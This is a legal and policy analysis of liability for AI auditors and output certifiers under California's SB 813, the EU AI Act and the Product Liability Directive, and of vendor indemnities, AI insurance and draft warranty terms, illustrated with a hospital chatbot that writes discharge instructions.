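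A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the two laws cover, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Those audits examine the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor might look at how the vendor of the hospital's chatbot tests new versions, which would result in a system certificate. Marking a patient's discharge sheet "checked, compliant" is not an audit of this kind, so the issuer would not have to register to do it. However, if the issuer's checker is an AI system, an auditor could examine the issuer's own controls, for example to see whether anyone would notice that the table of driving warnings had lost its entry for opioids.

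SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit. A 2026 Illinois bill goes further by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

SB 813 also leaves the auditor's liability to ordinary law. It neither protects a designated organisation from claims nor requires it to carry insurance. A patient who wanted to sue the organisation over a careless audit would have to bring a claim for negligent undertaking or something similar.

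### The legal shield that lawmakers dropped

The first version of SB 813 offered companies a much larger reward for certification. The table shows how certification's effect on an injury claim changed.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit on the claim |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but the claimant can rebut this with evidence |
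| September 2026, as signed | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim |

In the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have approved private certifiers, and the defence would have applied to any AI system they certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), read this as protecting both the developer and any business that used the system. Suppose the vendor had obtained a certificate for the hospital's chatbot, and the hospital kept using it after noticing that it repeatedly left out driving warnings. The injured patient could not have recovered damages from either the vendor or the hospital unless he proved intentional misconduct.

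Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of certification, sponsored the bill. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that companies would meet a heightened standard of care in return for protection from some legal risk. He accepted that risk would remain, but expected "a system of less risk than the industry standard". A group of academics and other experts also supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for an ordinary government agency to write the rules and that independent experts could update standards faster. Fathom itself could gain from the bill. It told the committee that it was one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier.

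This is a reasonable trade if certification makes companies more careful, but the burden would fall on the people injured by the remaining errors. If certification cut the hospital's wrong sheets from 500 a year to 250, fewer patients would receive one, but those who did would have less protection than before.

The committee doubted that certification would have even this benefit. A developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and a business using the system would have a reason not to look, because knowledge of a danger could help prove intent. Certifiers would also compete for clients by lowering their standards, and the heaviest penalty they faced under the draft was losing their designation. The evidence from Gujarat and credit ratings supports the committee's concern about falling standards, since a shield would have made a lenient certificate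 even more valuable to the client.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that the shield was unnecessary. It said a company could already cite compliance with a good standard in court as evidence of care, and should not escape liability by meeting a poor one. The final text is close to that position.

The presumption that replaced the defence would have changed less than it appears to. A patient who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and could have overcome the presumption with evidence of it. By January 2026, the list of the bill's provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) did not include even the presumption. TechNet, a trade group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that it lacked "clear incentives".

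In July, lawmakers agreed to add the clause about relevance. The clause lets the chatbot's vendor tell a jury that an independent auditor examined its controls. The patient can reply that the auditor never looked at driving advice. If the audit report had warned that medication lists were often incomplete and the vendor had done nothing, the patient would probably want the jury to see the report too.

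The clause applies only to an audit that follows a standard "identified under this chapter", but the law provides no way to identify one. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, raised this problem in a letter two weeks before the signing. Amendments in August had removed a state commission that would have written the standards, but left the reference to them. The association also predicted that companies would buy audits to keep a jury from holding the lack of one against them.

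The association asked lawmakers to rule out using the lack of an audit as proof of negligence. The law says that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability, but lawmakers declined the request, so a patient could still argue that a careful vendor would have had an audit. OpenAI is a member of the association but supported both bills, according to Xinhua.

### When Europe requires a notified body

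The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, defines two groups of "high-risk" systems. One covers AI in products such as machinery and medical devices that already need an outside check under older safety laws. The organisation that does this check must now also check the AI Act's requirements. The other covers AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement.

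For most of the listed uses, companies can assess their own systems. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that the main exception is for biometric systems, such as some kinds of facial recognition. A provider of these systems must use a notified body if there are no official technical standards or if it has not fully followed them. European standards bodies were still writing those standards in May 2026, so the exception could cover every such provider at first. Lawmakers originally wanted outside checks for more systems but did not want to rush governments into setting up enough notified bodies.

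A chatbot that writes discharge instructions is not on the list of sensitive uses, so it would need a notified body only if it counted as a medical device of a kind that already requires one. The vendor, not the hospital, would then deal with the notified body, because the Act treats the vendor as the system's provider and the hospital as a "deployer", a business that uses someone else's system.

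The Act's rules for appointing notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. As first adopted, its requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, and Langenbucher, writing in May 2026, expected a postponement. If the proposed dates are now law, even a facial recognition company does not yet need a certificate under the Act.

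Notified bodies face stricter rules on independence than California's auditors. They may not help to design, sell or use the high-risk systems they assess, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. SB 813 requires an auditor to manage such conflicts but does not expressly ban consultancy. Even so, a European provider generally chooses its own notified body and pays it under a private contract, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland.

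The certificate covers the AI system as a whole, so a hospital that printed the notified body's name on each discharge sheet would wrongly imply that the body had checked that sheet.

### Whom the insurance protects

Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires a notified body to have appropriate liability insurance for its assessments, unless the government takes on the liability or does the assessments itself. It does not specify whose claims the insurance must cover. They might be claims by the provider, for example over a wrongly refused certificate, or by people injured by a wrongly certified system.

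Langenbucher thinks the first reading is more likely. The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, and in her view European lawmakers left damages to the law on defective products, which does not cover certifiers. On this reading, the insurance divides risk between the notified body and its client.

The argument does show that the insurance rule itself gives the patient no claim. The Court of Justice reached the same conclusion about a similar rule for medical devices in *Schmitt*. But national law may give him one, as the German and French courts accepted for women with PIP implants. If so, a policy that excluded his claim would leave one of the largest risks of the notified body's work uninsured, and a government could reasonably say the insurance was not "appropriate". Article 31(9) refers to the body's assessments and does not limit the cover to claims by clients.

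Until a court decides the point, the wording of the policy matters a great deal. A hospital buying a certified system could ask whether the policy covers claims by patients, but a patient cannot realistically do this before an operation.

### The new rules on defective products

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, keeps the 1985 rules for products already on the market or in service by 9 December 2026. A chatbot the hospital installed in November would therefore start under the old rules, but a substantial later change could bring it under the new ones.

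The manufacturer's strict liability covers death, injury, damage to property and some losses of data. If the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove the defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume either one when it seems likely. The cyclist whom the patient knocked down could claim on the same terms, since the directive protects any person who suffers the damage, whether or not they bought or used the product.

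The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to deal with claims based on fault, and formally withdrew it in October 2025. The withdrawal changed little for certifiers because, as Langenbucher points out, neither directive would have covered them.

She says this because a certifier does not make the product it certifies. But the maker of a faulty component is strictly liable along with the maker of the finished product, and an output checker can be both a certifier and a piece of software inside the product. No court appears to have decided how the directive applies to such a checker, and Langenbucher does not discuss the question, so any answer is an inference from the directive's wording.

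Under the directive, a component can be a tangible or intangible item built into a product or connected to it. It can also be a "related service", a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, it made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer supplied the component or agreed to its inclusion.

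Suppose the chatbot's vendor builds the issuer's checker into the chatbot, which releases a discharge sheet only if the checker passes it. The checker easily fits the definition of a component. It would probably be defective if its table of driving warnings lacked the entry for opioids. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the directive requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose.

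The issuer would reply that its checker did not make the chatbot defective, because the chatbot wrote the wrong advice and the checker only missed it. That defence is weak if the vendor sold the two together. A faulty lid lock makes a pressure cooker unsafe even though the lock does not produce the steam. The issuer would have a stronger defence if its checker had worked as designed and this sheet was one of the 5% of bad ones that even a good checker misses, because people are not necessarily entitled to expect a checker that catches everything.

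Other arrangements are less clear.

| Arrangement | Likely position of the issuer |
|---|---|
| The vendor builds the issuer's software into the chatbot | Probably the maker of a component |
| The chatbot cannot release a sheet until the issuer's server approves it, and the vendor set this up | Probably the provider of a related service, which counts as a component |
| The hospital buys the checking software separately | Possibly the manufacturer of a product in its own right |
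| The issuer runs its own software and sends the hospital only a verdict, which the hospital may ignore | Uncertain, but closer to an ordinary service |
| The issuer's pharmacist reads each sheet | A service, so strict liability probably does not apply |

An issuer whose software can block a bad sheet could therefore face more liability than one that only offers an opinion. The Louisiana ruling on Amazon supports the same conclusion for negligence. Lawmakers might not want this result, because blocking bad sheets protects patients better than only offering an opinion.

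The issuer can also argue that it supplied only information. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice, not the paper. The preamble to the new directive likewise says that information is not a product. By this reasoning, neither the words on a discharge sheet nor the mark beside them would be a product.

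But the patient could claim that the defect was in the software that wrote or checked the sheet, rather than in the sheet itself. These programs are made to produce or check advice, whereas a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice. If his claim failed just because the harm came through words, the directive would give little protection against chatbots, even though lawmakers deliberately included software. A court could still reject the claim, since the preamble does not address harmful information produced by software.

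An issuer that does count as a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the vendor's instructions, such as an instruction to check only doses. The directive also does not require it to compensate anyone for purely financial loss. But it cannot use a disclaimer to exclude its liability to the people it injures.

### Should certifiers be strictly liable?

Lawmakers could settle these doubts by making every certifier strictly liable. Frank Partnoy, an American law professor, has argued for a modified form of strict liability for "gatekeepers" in financial markets, firms such as auditors and rating agencies that can stop misconduct by refusing to approve it. Langenbucher sets out Partnoy's side of the debate but rejects the idea for AI.

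Supporters of strict liability think that reputation does too little to keep gatekeepers honest, and their main example is the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. A gatekeeper and its client can agree not to sue each other, but they cannot waive the rights of outsiders, who are also more willing to sue than a client who benefited from the false certificate. Under strict liability, the court also does not have to decide how much care was reasonable. Partnoy would soften the rule by capping how much a gatekeeper has to pay.

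This would help the injured patient a lot. He would have to show that the mark was false and had caused his crash, but he would not need the issuer's internal records to prove carelessness. The issuer would also have a reason to improve its checker beyond what a court would require whenever the improvement cost less than the injuries it prevented.

Langenbucher first objects that the standards are unsettled. A financial auditor applies terms such as "materiality" that accountants have used for decades, while experts still disagree about what makes an AI system "fair" or "explainable". New York City, for example, requires employers to have some hiring software audited for bias, but its measure misses certain kinds of unequal treatment. If nobody can predict what a court will call an error, insurance becomes expensive and certifiers demand more precautions than are worthwhile.

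Her other objections concern the certifiers themselves. New firms have no reputation to lose yet, so some may find it profitable to please clients with generous certificates. The public is likely to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, although the certifier may have examined only one aspect of it, with limited access to the system. Strict liability would then make the certifier pay for harm that the developer could have prevented more cheaply.

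A firm's lack of reputation seems to be a reason to hold it more liable, since it has no good name to protect and needs another incentive to be careful. But liability will not deter a start-up that has few assets and can close. Compulsory insurance would help, if insurers were willing to sell it.

Langenbucher's argument about standards is strong for a certificate that says an AI system is fair, but much weaker for many output certificates. "Driving warnings checked against drug labels" is fairly definite. The issuer wrote it, chose the checker and could have printed something narrower. If the table of warnings was wrong, the issuer could probably also have corrected it most cheaply. Strict liability would avoid much of what worries her if it covered only breaches of the exact rule printed on the sheet, rather than every injury that follows a marked sheet.

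She also raises adverse selection. A certifier that cannot tell careful clients from careless ones has to charge them all for the average risk, which may drive the careful ones away. In the earlier example, one writer breaks the rule on 1% of outputs and the other on 10%. If they produced equal numbers of outputs, about 1 in 338 of their combined certificates would be wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,940 of the careful writer's own. The careful writer would therefore pay nearly six times what its own risk warrants.

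An auditor who visits once a year might have this problem, but the issuer of output certificates sees every output. Its checker would reject about 3% of the careful writer's work and 11% of the other's, so the issuer could notice the difference within days and charge accordingly.

The United States and Germany have avoided strict liability for financial auditors, even after the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. Germany raised the caps on auditors' liability to their own clients, and removed them for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. Both countries relied mainly on closer supervision.

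### Langenbucher's alternatives

Langenbucher would also rely mainly on rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Certifiers would publish their general testing methods and standards, and attach a short certificate or score to each system they assess. The public would learn what the certifier tests, while the details of how each client met the requirements would stay private. Other certifiers and lawmakers could compare the methods and improve them. She accepts that certifiers would lose some trade secrets this way and that methods might be fixed in place too early.

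SB 813 adopts part of this idea by requiring designated organisations to report summaries of their methods every year. But a method that seems sound when described can still work badly in use, as Workado's customers could have found, so issuers of output certificates would also need to publish their results.

She also wants certifiers to meet requirements for competence and independence like those for notified bodies. She proposes that clients set up a committee similar to a company's audit committee, the group of directors that deals with its auditors. The new committee would include people who understand both the technology and the law, because programmers and lawyers often use the same words differently.

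At the hospital, this could be a pharmacist, a doctor and a software engineer who receive the issuer's warnings directly and can stop the chatbot. They would be well placed to notice that the vendor thinks "compliant" means the doses match, while the nurses think it means the sheet is safe to hand over.

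## Indemnities, insurance and the price of a warranty on AI outputs

A hospital can ask its suppliers to promise by contract that they will pay for losses caused by bad outputs, without waiting for courts to decide when an issuer is liable. Some large AI vendors already make a promise of this kind, but it covers copyright, not safety.

### What Microsoft will pay for

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends business customers against third parties who claim that an output of its AI products infringes their intellectual property. When it extended the commitment to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2023, Microsoft said it would also pay any adverse judgments. According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, the commitment covers "any Copilot", Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, and eligible Azure OpenAI models. SAMexpert notes that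 customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, a product for building their own agents, lose the protection for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards.

Under the terms Microsoft published in August 2026, a customer loses the protection if it switches off or evades the product's filters, should know that its use of the output is likely to infringe, or had no right to use the material it put in. The commitment excludes trademark claims over commercial use of an output. If a product has adjustable safety settings, the customer must also adopt a separate list of safeguards.

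Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what a customer must do to be covered against copyright claims. A company that builds a writing tool on Azure OpenAI must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test the tool for copied content and keep the test report. It must also run one filter that blocks known protected text and another that blocks attempts to bypass the model's rules. Some customers let the protected-text filter run after the user has begun to see the text. Microsoft won't cover text that the filter flags afterwards.

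A customer who makes a claim has to show that it met all these requirements. One of them is running the filter, so a certificate proving that a named filter ran would help. Berry (2025), an analyst who follows Microsoft, predicted that few customers would meet the requirements.

The list can also change during a subscription, usually with six months' notice. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records another edit, on 15 November, to the terms on AI outputs, so a customer needs to keep a copy of the terms that applied when it produced the disputed text.

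Microsoft's terms require the customer to indemnify Microsoft for claims arising from "High-Risk Use", which they define as any use in which an error in the service could cause death or serious injury. That probably includes telling patients whether they can drive. The indemnity covers even claims that Microsoft itself was negligent, and no cap in the contract limits what the customer owes. A hospital that builds its chatbot on Azure could get Microsoft's help with a copyright claim if a discharge sheet copies a textbook. But if the sheet wrongly clears a patient to drive and an injured cyclist sues both the hospital and Microsoft, the hospital may have to pay Microsoft's lawyers as well as its own.

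Microsoft can reasonably defend some of this because it doesn't know what each customer will build, whereas the hospital can decide whether a pharmacist reads the sheets. That argument is much weaker if the hospital took sensible precautions and the fault was in the model.

Google's indemnity has similar exclusions, judging by the undated clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. For example, a customer loses the indemnity by disabling filters or source citations, or by continuing to use an output after the rightsholder complains. The software vendor IPsoft offers less protection, because its indemnity excludes infringement claims over outputs. IPsoft also states in its terms that it does not test or verify outputs or guarantee their accuracy, and it tells customers to review everything themselves.

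SAMexpert reports that Microsoft's standard consulting terms now exclude any warranty on the agents and code its consultants deliver, even if the customer paid for them. Microsoft promises only to do the work professionally, and if it fails to, the stated remedy is to repeat the work or refund the price.

### Insurance for AI errors in 2026

An issuer that offers more than these vendors do will need money to back its promise. One type of insurance covers what a vendor owes its customer if a model falls short of the accuracy the vendor guaranteed. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, describes one such policy, launched in February with a limit of 15 million euros or dollars. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples, such as a fraud detector guaranteed to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions.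 Before offering cover, the insurer compares the model's past predictions with what happened.

That comparison is easier for some products than for others. Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?* describes cover for MKIII, a firm whose software assesses borrowers. The policy pays if defaults exceed a set level, and a lender always finds out which borrowers default. A hospital learns which discharge sheets were wrong only if somebody re-reads them, so an issuer would need regular re-checks before it could buy this kind of cover.

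A threshold also leaves ordinary errors uncovered. If the issuer guarantees that its checker will catch 95% of bad sheets, and it catches exactly that share, the insurer owes nothing for the 5% it misses, even if one of them hurts a patient.

Munich Re also insures models that companies build for themselves. *aiSelf*, a promotional page, gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with AI. The insurer pays if the AI makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". For discharge sheets, the equivalent would be a mistake that a pharmacist would not have made. This would cover individual errors, but the two sides would still argue over what a competent pharmacist would have noticed, much as in a negligence case.

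A second type of insurance depends on a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, tests AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers liability cover. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that agents with better audit results get better terms. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company to put such a policy into effect, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

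That is about 417 tests per category. Even if the tests had been a random sample of real calls and the agents had passed them all, the results would support only the claim that the failure rate in each category was below about 1 in 140. Because the tests were deliberately hostile, they may reveal more weaknesses than ordinary calls would, but they cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on ordinary calls.

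Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The vendor decides which agent to submit and chooses the auditor who collects the rest of the evidence. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

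This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid the claims. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by the security vendor Mindgard, says AIUC's exposure comes through commissions on a partner insurer's business, some of them contingent. Contingent commissions usually depend on how profitable the policies are, so after a bad year AIUC might lose income while the partner paid the claims. That is still a better incentive than Gujarat's pollution auditors had. A buyer should ask how much of each loss AIUC bears and remember that AIUC-1 is a system certificate.

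Meanwhile, ordinary business insurance is becoming less dependable for AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big I, an insurance agents' association. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

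The law firm Cohen Seglias, in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, expects insurers to adopt Verisk's exclusion wording quickly, since Verisk's standard forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Many other policies do not mention AI, which Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes as a likely source of disputes.

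Verisk's exclusion could affect an issuer that uses no AI. A program that looks up drugs in a table is not generative AI under the definition, which requires a system that is trained on data and can create content. But the patient's injury would arise out of a chatbot's text, and the insurer could refuse to pay on that ground.

Specialist insurers are selling policies to fill the gap. According to Big I, Testudo's planned policy covers injuries to people who rely on AI outputs, but Testudo would not initially insure companies that sell AI products. The hospital could therefore apply, but the chatbot's vendor could not at first. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

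### What a full warranty would cost

Suppose an issuer promises to pay for every loss that a false clearance causes. Over a year it issues 970,700 certificates, of which 500 are false, as with the good checker described earlier. If one false clearance in ten causes a $1,000 loss, the issuer should expect to pay $50,000 for 50 losses, or about 5.2 cents per certificate, before staff costs, legal costs and profit.

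A one-cent fee would raise $9,707, or about $194 per loss. An issuer that charged so little could keep its promise only by capping payments, as website certificate authorities do.

These inputs are all assumptions, and the price is sensitive to them. If just one of the 50 losses were a serious crash costing $100,000, the total would rise to $149,000, or about 15 cents a certificate. The table keeps each loss at $1,000 and varies the number of bad outputs that get through.

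| What happens during the year | False clearances | Expected losses | Cost per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker works and 1% of outputs are bad | 500 | $50,000 | 5.2 cents |
| The checker works but 10% of outputs are bad | 5,000 | $500,000 | 56 cents |
| The checker fails and passes all 10,000 bad outputs | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | About $1 |

If errors are independent, ordinary losses are easy to budget for, because the issuer will have between about 36 and 64 of them in 19 years out of 20. An unnoticed failure of the checker is a greater danger. If the chance of one is 5% a year, average annual losses nearly double to $97,500, or 10 cents a certificate. An issuer that charged 10 cents would still need ten years of fees to pay for one failure.

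Catching the failure early is worth almost as much as the original warranty. If re-checks stopped it after a month, average losses would fall to about $54,000. A pharmacist would need about 500 hours a year to re-read 500 marked sheets a month, which would cost $40,000 at $80 an hour. The re-checks would barely pay for themselves if a loss is $1,000, but would easily do so if it is $10,000.

The issuer could sensibly pay ordinary losses out of its fees and insure against failure, which is roughly what a performance policy does. But an insurer has to worry about many issuers failing together. Suppose it covers 100 issuers, each with a 5% annual chance of a $1 million failure. If they fail independently, it should expect to pay about $5 million a year. If they all depend on the same language model, it might pay nothing for years and then $100 million at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*,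 a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that dependence on a few model providers could cause such correlated losses. It argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on matters such as incident data and standards.

### Draft terms for the hospital's certificate

The hospital's contract with the issuer might say:

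1. Each marked sheet carries a serial number and the words "Doses and driving warnings checked against this patient's drug list. Nothing else checked."
2. The issuer promises that on every marked sheet the doses match the list and each drug that affects driving has its warning. This promise does not depend on whether the issuer was careless.
3. If a marked sheet breaks the rule, the issuer reimburses the hospital for what it must pay anyone injured as a result, up to $1 million a year. This covers all reliance before the issuer withdraws the mark, even if the claim comes later.
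4. The hospital takes the drug list from its own prescribing records and tells the issuer before it changes the chatbot or the records system.
5. The hospital approves the rule. The issuer keeps the table of driving warnings up to date and reports any gap in the rule that it notices or should notice.
6. The issuer compares the drug lists with the pharmacy's records every day, pays an independent pharmacist to re-read a random sample of marked sheets each month, and reports any serious fault within two hours.
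7. The issuer keeps its signing key in secure hardware and logs every signature.
8. The marks apply only to adults going home from this hospital.
9. The issuer carries insurance that covers injuries to patients and bystanders and has no exclusion for AI.
10. Nothing here limits what an injured person can claim.

The limit in the third term is a guess. If the checker failed for a whole year at this hospital, it would pass about 500 bad sheets and cause about 50 losses, so $1 million would cover them at an average of $20,000 each. The issuer would also want to raise its fee if the chatbot started making more mistakes, because its costs would rise tenfold if the share of bad sheets went from 1% to 10%.

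### Who pays for five kinds of error

These terms determine how the hospital and the issuer ultimately split the cost of a claim. The patient can still sue either or both.

| Error | Who normally pays | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| False information supplied | The hospital | The issuer, once its logs should have revealed the problem |
| A wrong rule | The hospital for what the rule leaves out, the issuer for errors in its table | The issuer, if it knew of the gap and kept quiet |
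| A checker's mistake | The issuer | The hospital, for losses above the limit |
| A stolen signing key | The issuer | The hospital, if its staff let the thief in |
| Use outside the stated scope | Whoever extended the use | The issuer, if it encouraged that use |

The hospital should pay for a false drug list because it controls the records, can correct them, and already needs insurance for mistakes in patient care. But after the PIP litigation, a certificate issuer could hardly expect to escape liability if it ignored a day of lists without a single opioid. A patient who hides that he takes a sleeping pill may have to bear part of his own loss, since nobody else could have known.

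The hospital and the issuer have to split responsibility for the rule. The hospital's doctors know what patients need to be told, so the hospital should pay if the rule never mentioned driving. The issuer can correct a missing entry in its table once for all its clients, and should pay if it doesn't.

A checker's mistake is the easiest case. The issuer should pay for it, because the hospital cannot see inside the checker and the issuer can test it, improve it and include the expected losses in the price. This applies even to the 5% of bad sheets that a good checker misses, whether or not anyone was careless, because the hospital bought the mark so that it would not have to find those sheets itself.

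A criminal who stole the issuer's key could sell valid marks to a clinic that checks nothing. The issuer would say that it never made those statements, and a court might agree. The clinic's patients would then have to argue that the issuer was careless with the key. The contract above would not help them, because the clinic never signed it. Only the issuer can protect the key, so it is the natural party to insure against theft. It may need a separate policy, since cover like Mosaic's pays for a missed accuracy target and not for a cyberattack, but a cyber policy may not cover patients' physical injuries.

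If the hospital starts putting the marks on children's sheets, it should pay for the resulting errors, because it chose to exceed a limit it had agreed to. A relying party can also misuse a sheet. A patient who gives his sheet to his brother, who takes a different painkiller, has no good reason to think anyone checked it for the brother. A patient who follows his own sheet is using it as intended, so he should bear none of the resulting loss.

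### Where a disclaimer would fail

The $1 million limit would not ordinarily bind the patient, who did not sign the contract. Microsoft's medical disclaimer could help the company in a dispute with the hospital, but it has the same weakness against the patient, who has probably never seen it.

Printing "the issuer accepts no liability" on the sheet would not protect the issuer much either. Hearst could not rely on its refund offer to limit its liability for an injury, and a patient who receives the sheet as he leaves hospital has even less chance to bargain than a shopper. In Europe, the directive on defective products would bar such a disclaimer if the issuer counts as a component maker.

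"Ask your doctor before driving" is a harder case because it is useful advice. If the sheet left out the driving warning, a court might find the patient partly at fault because of that line. If he read on the sheet that he could drive, he would reasonably think the hospital had already answered the question.

A statement of scope, such as "driving advice not checked", is more likely to work, but it must be true and visible to the patient. A large green tick with the limits in tiny print would invite the same half-truth argument as "checked, compliant". Even a clear statement would protect only the issuer, since the hospital still gave the patient the advice.
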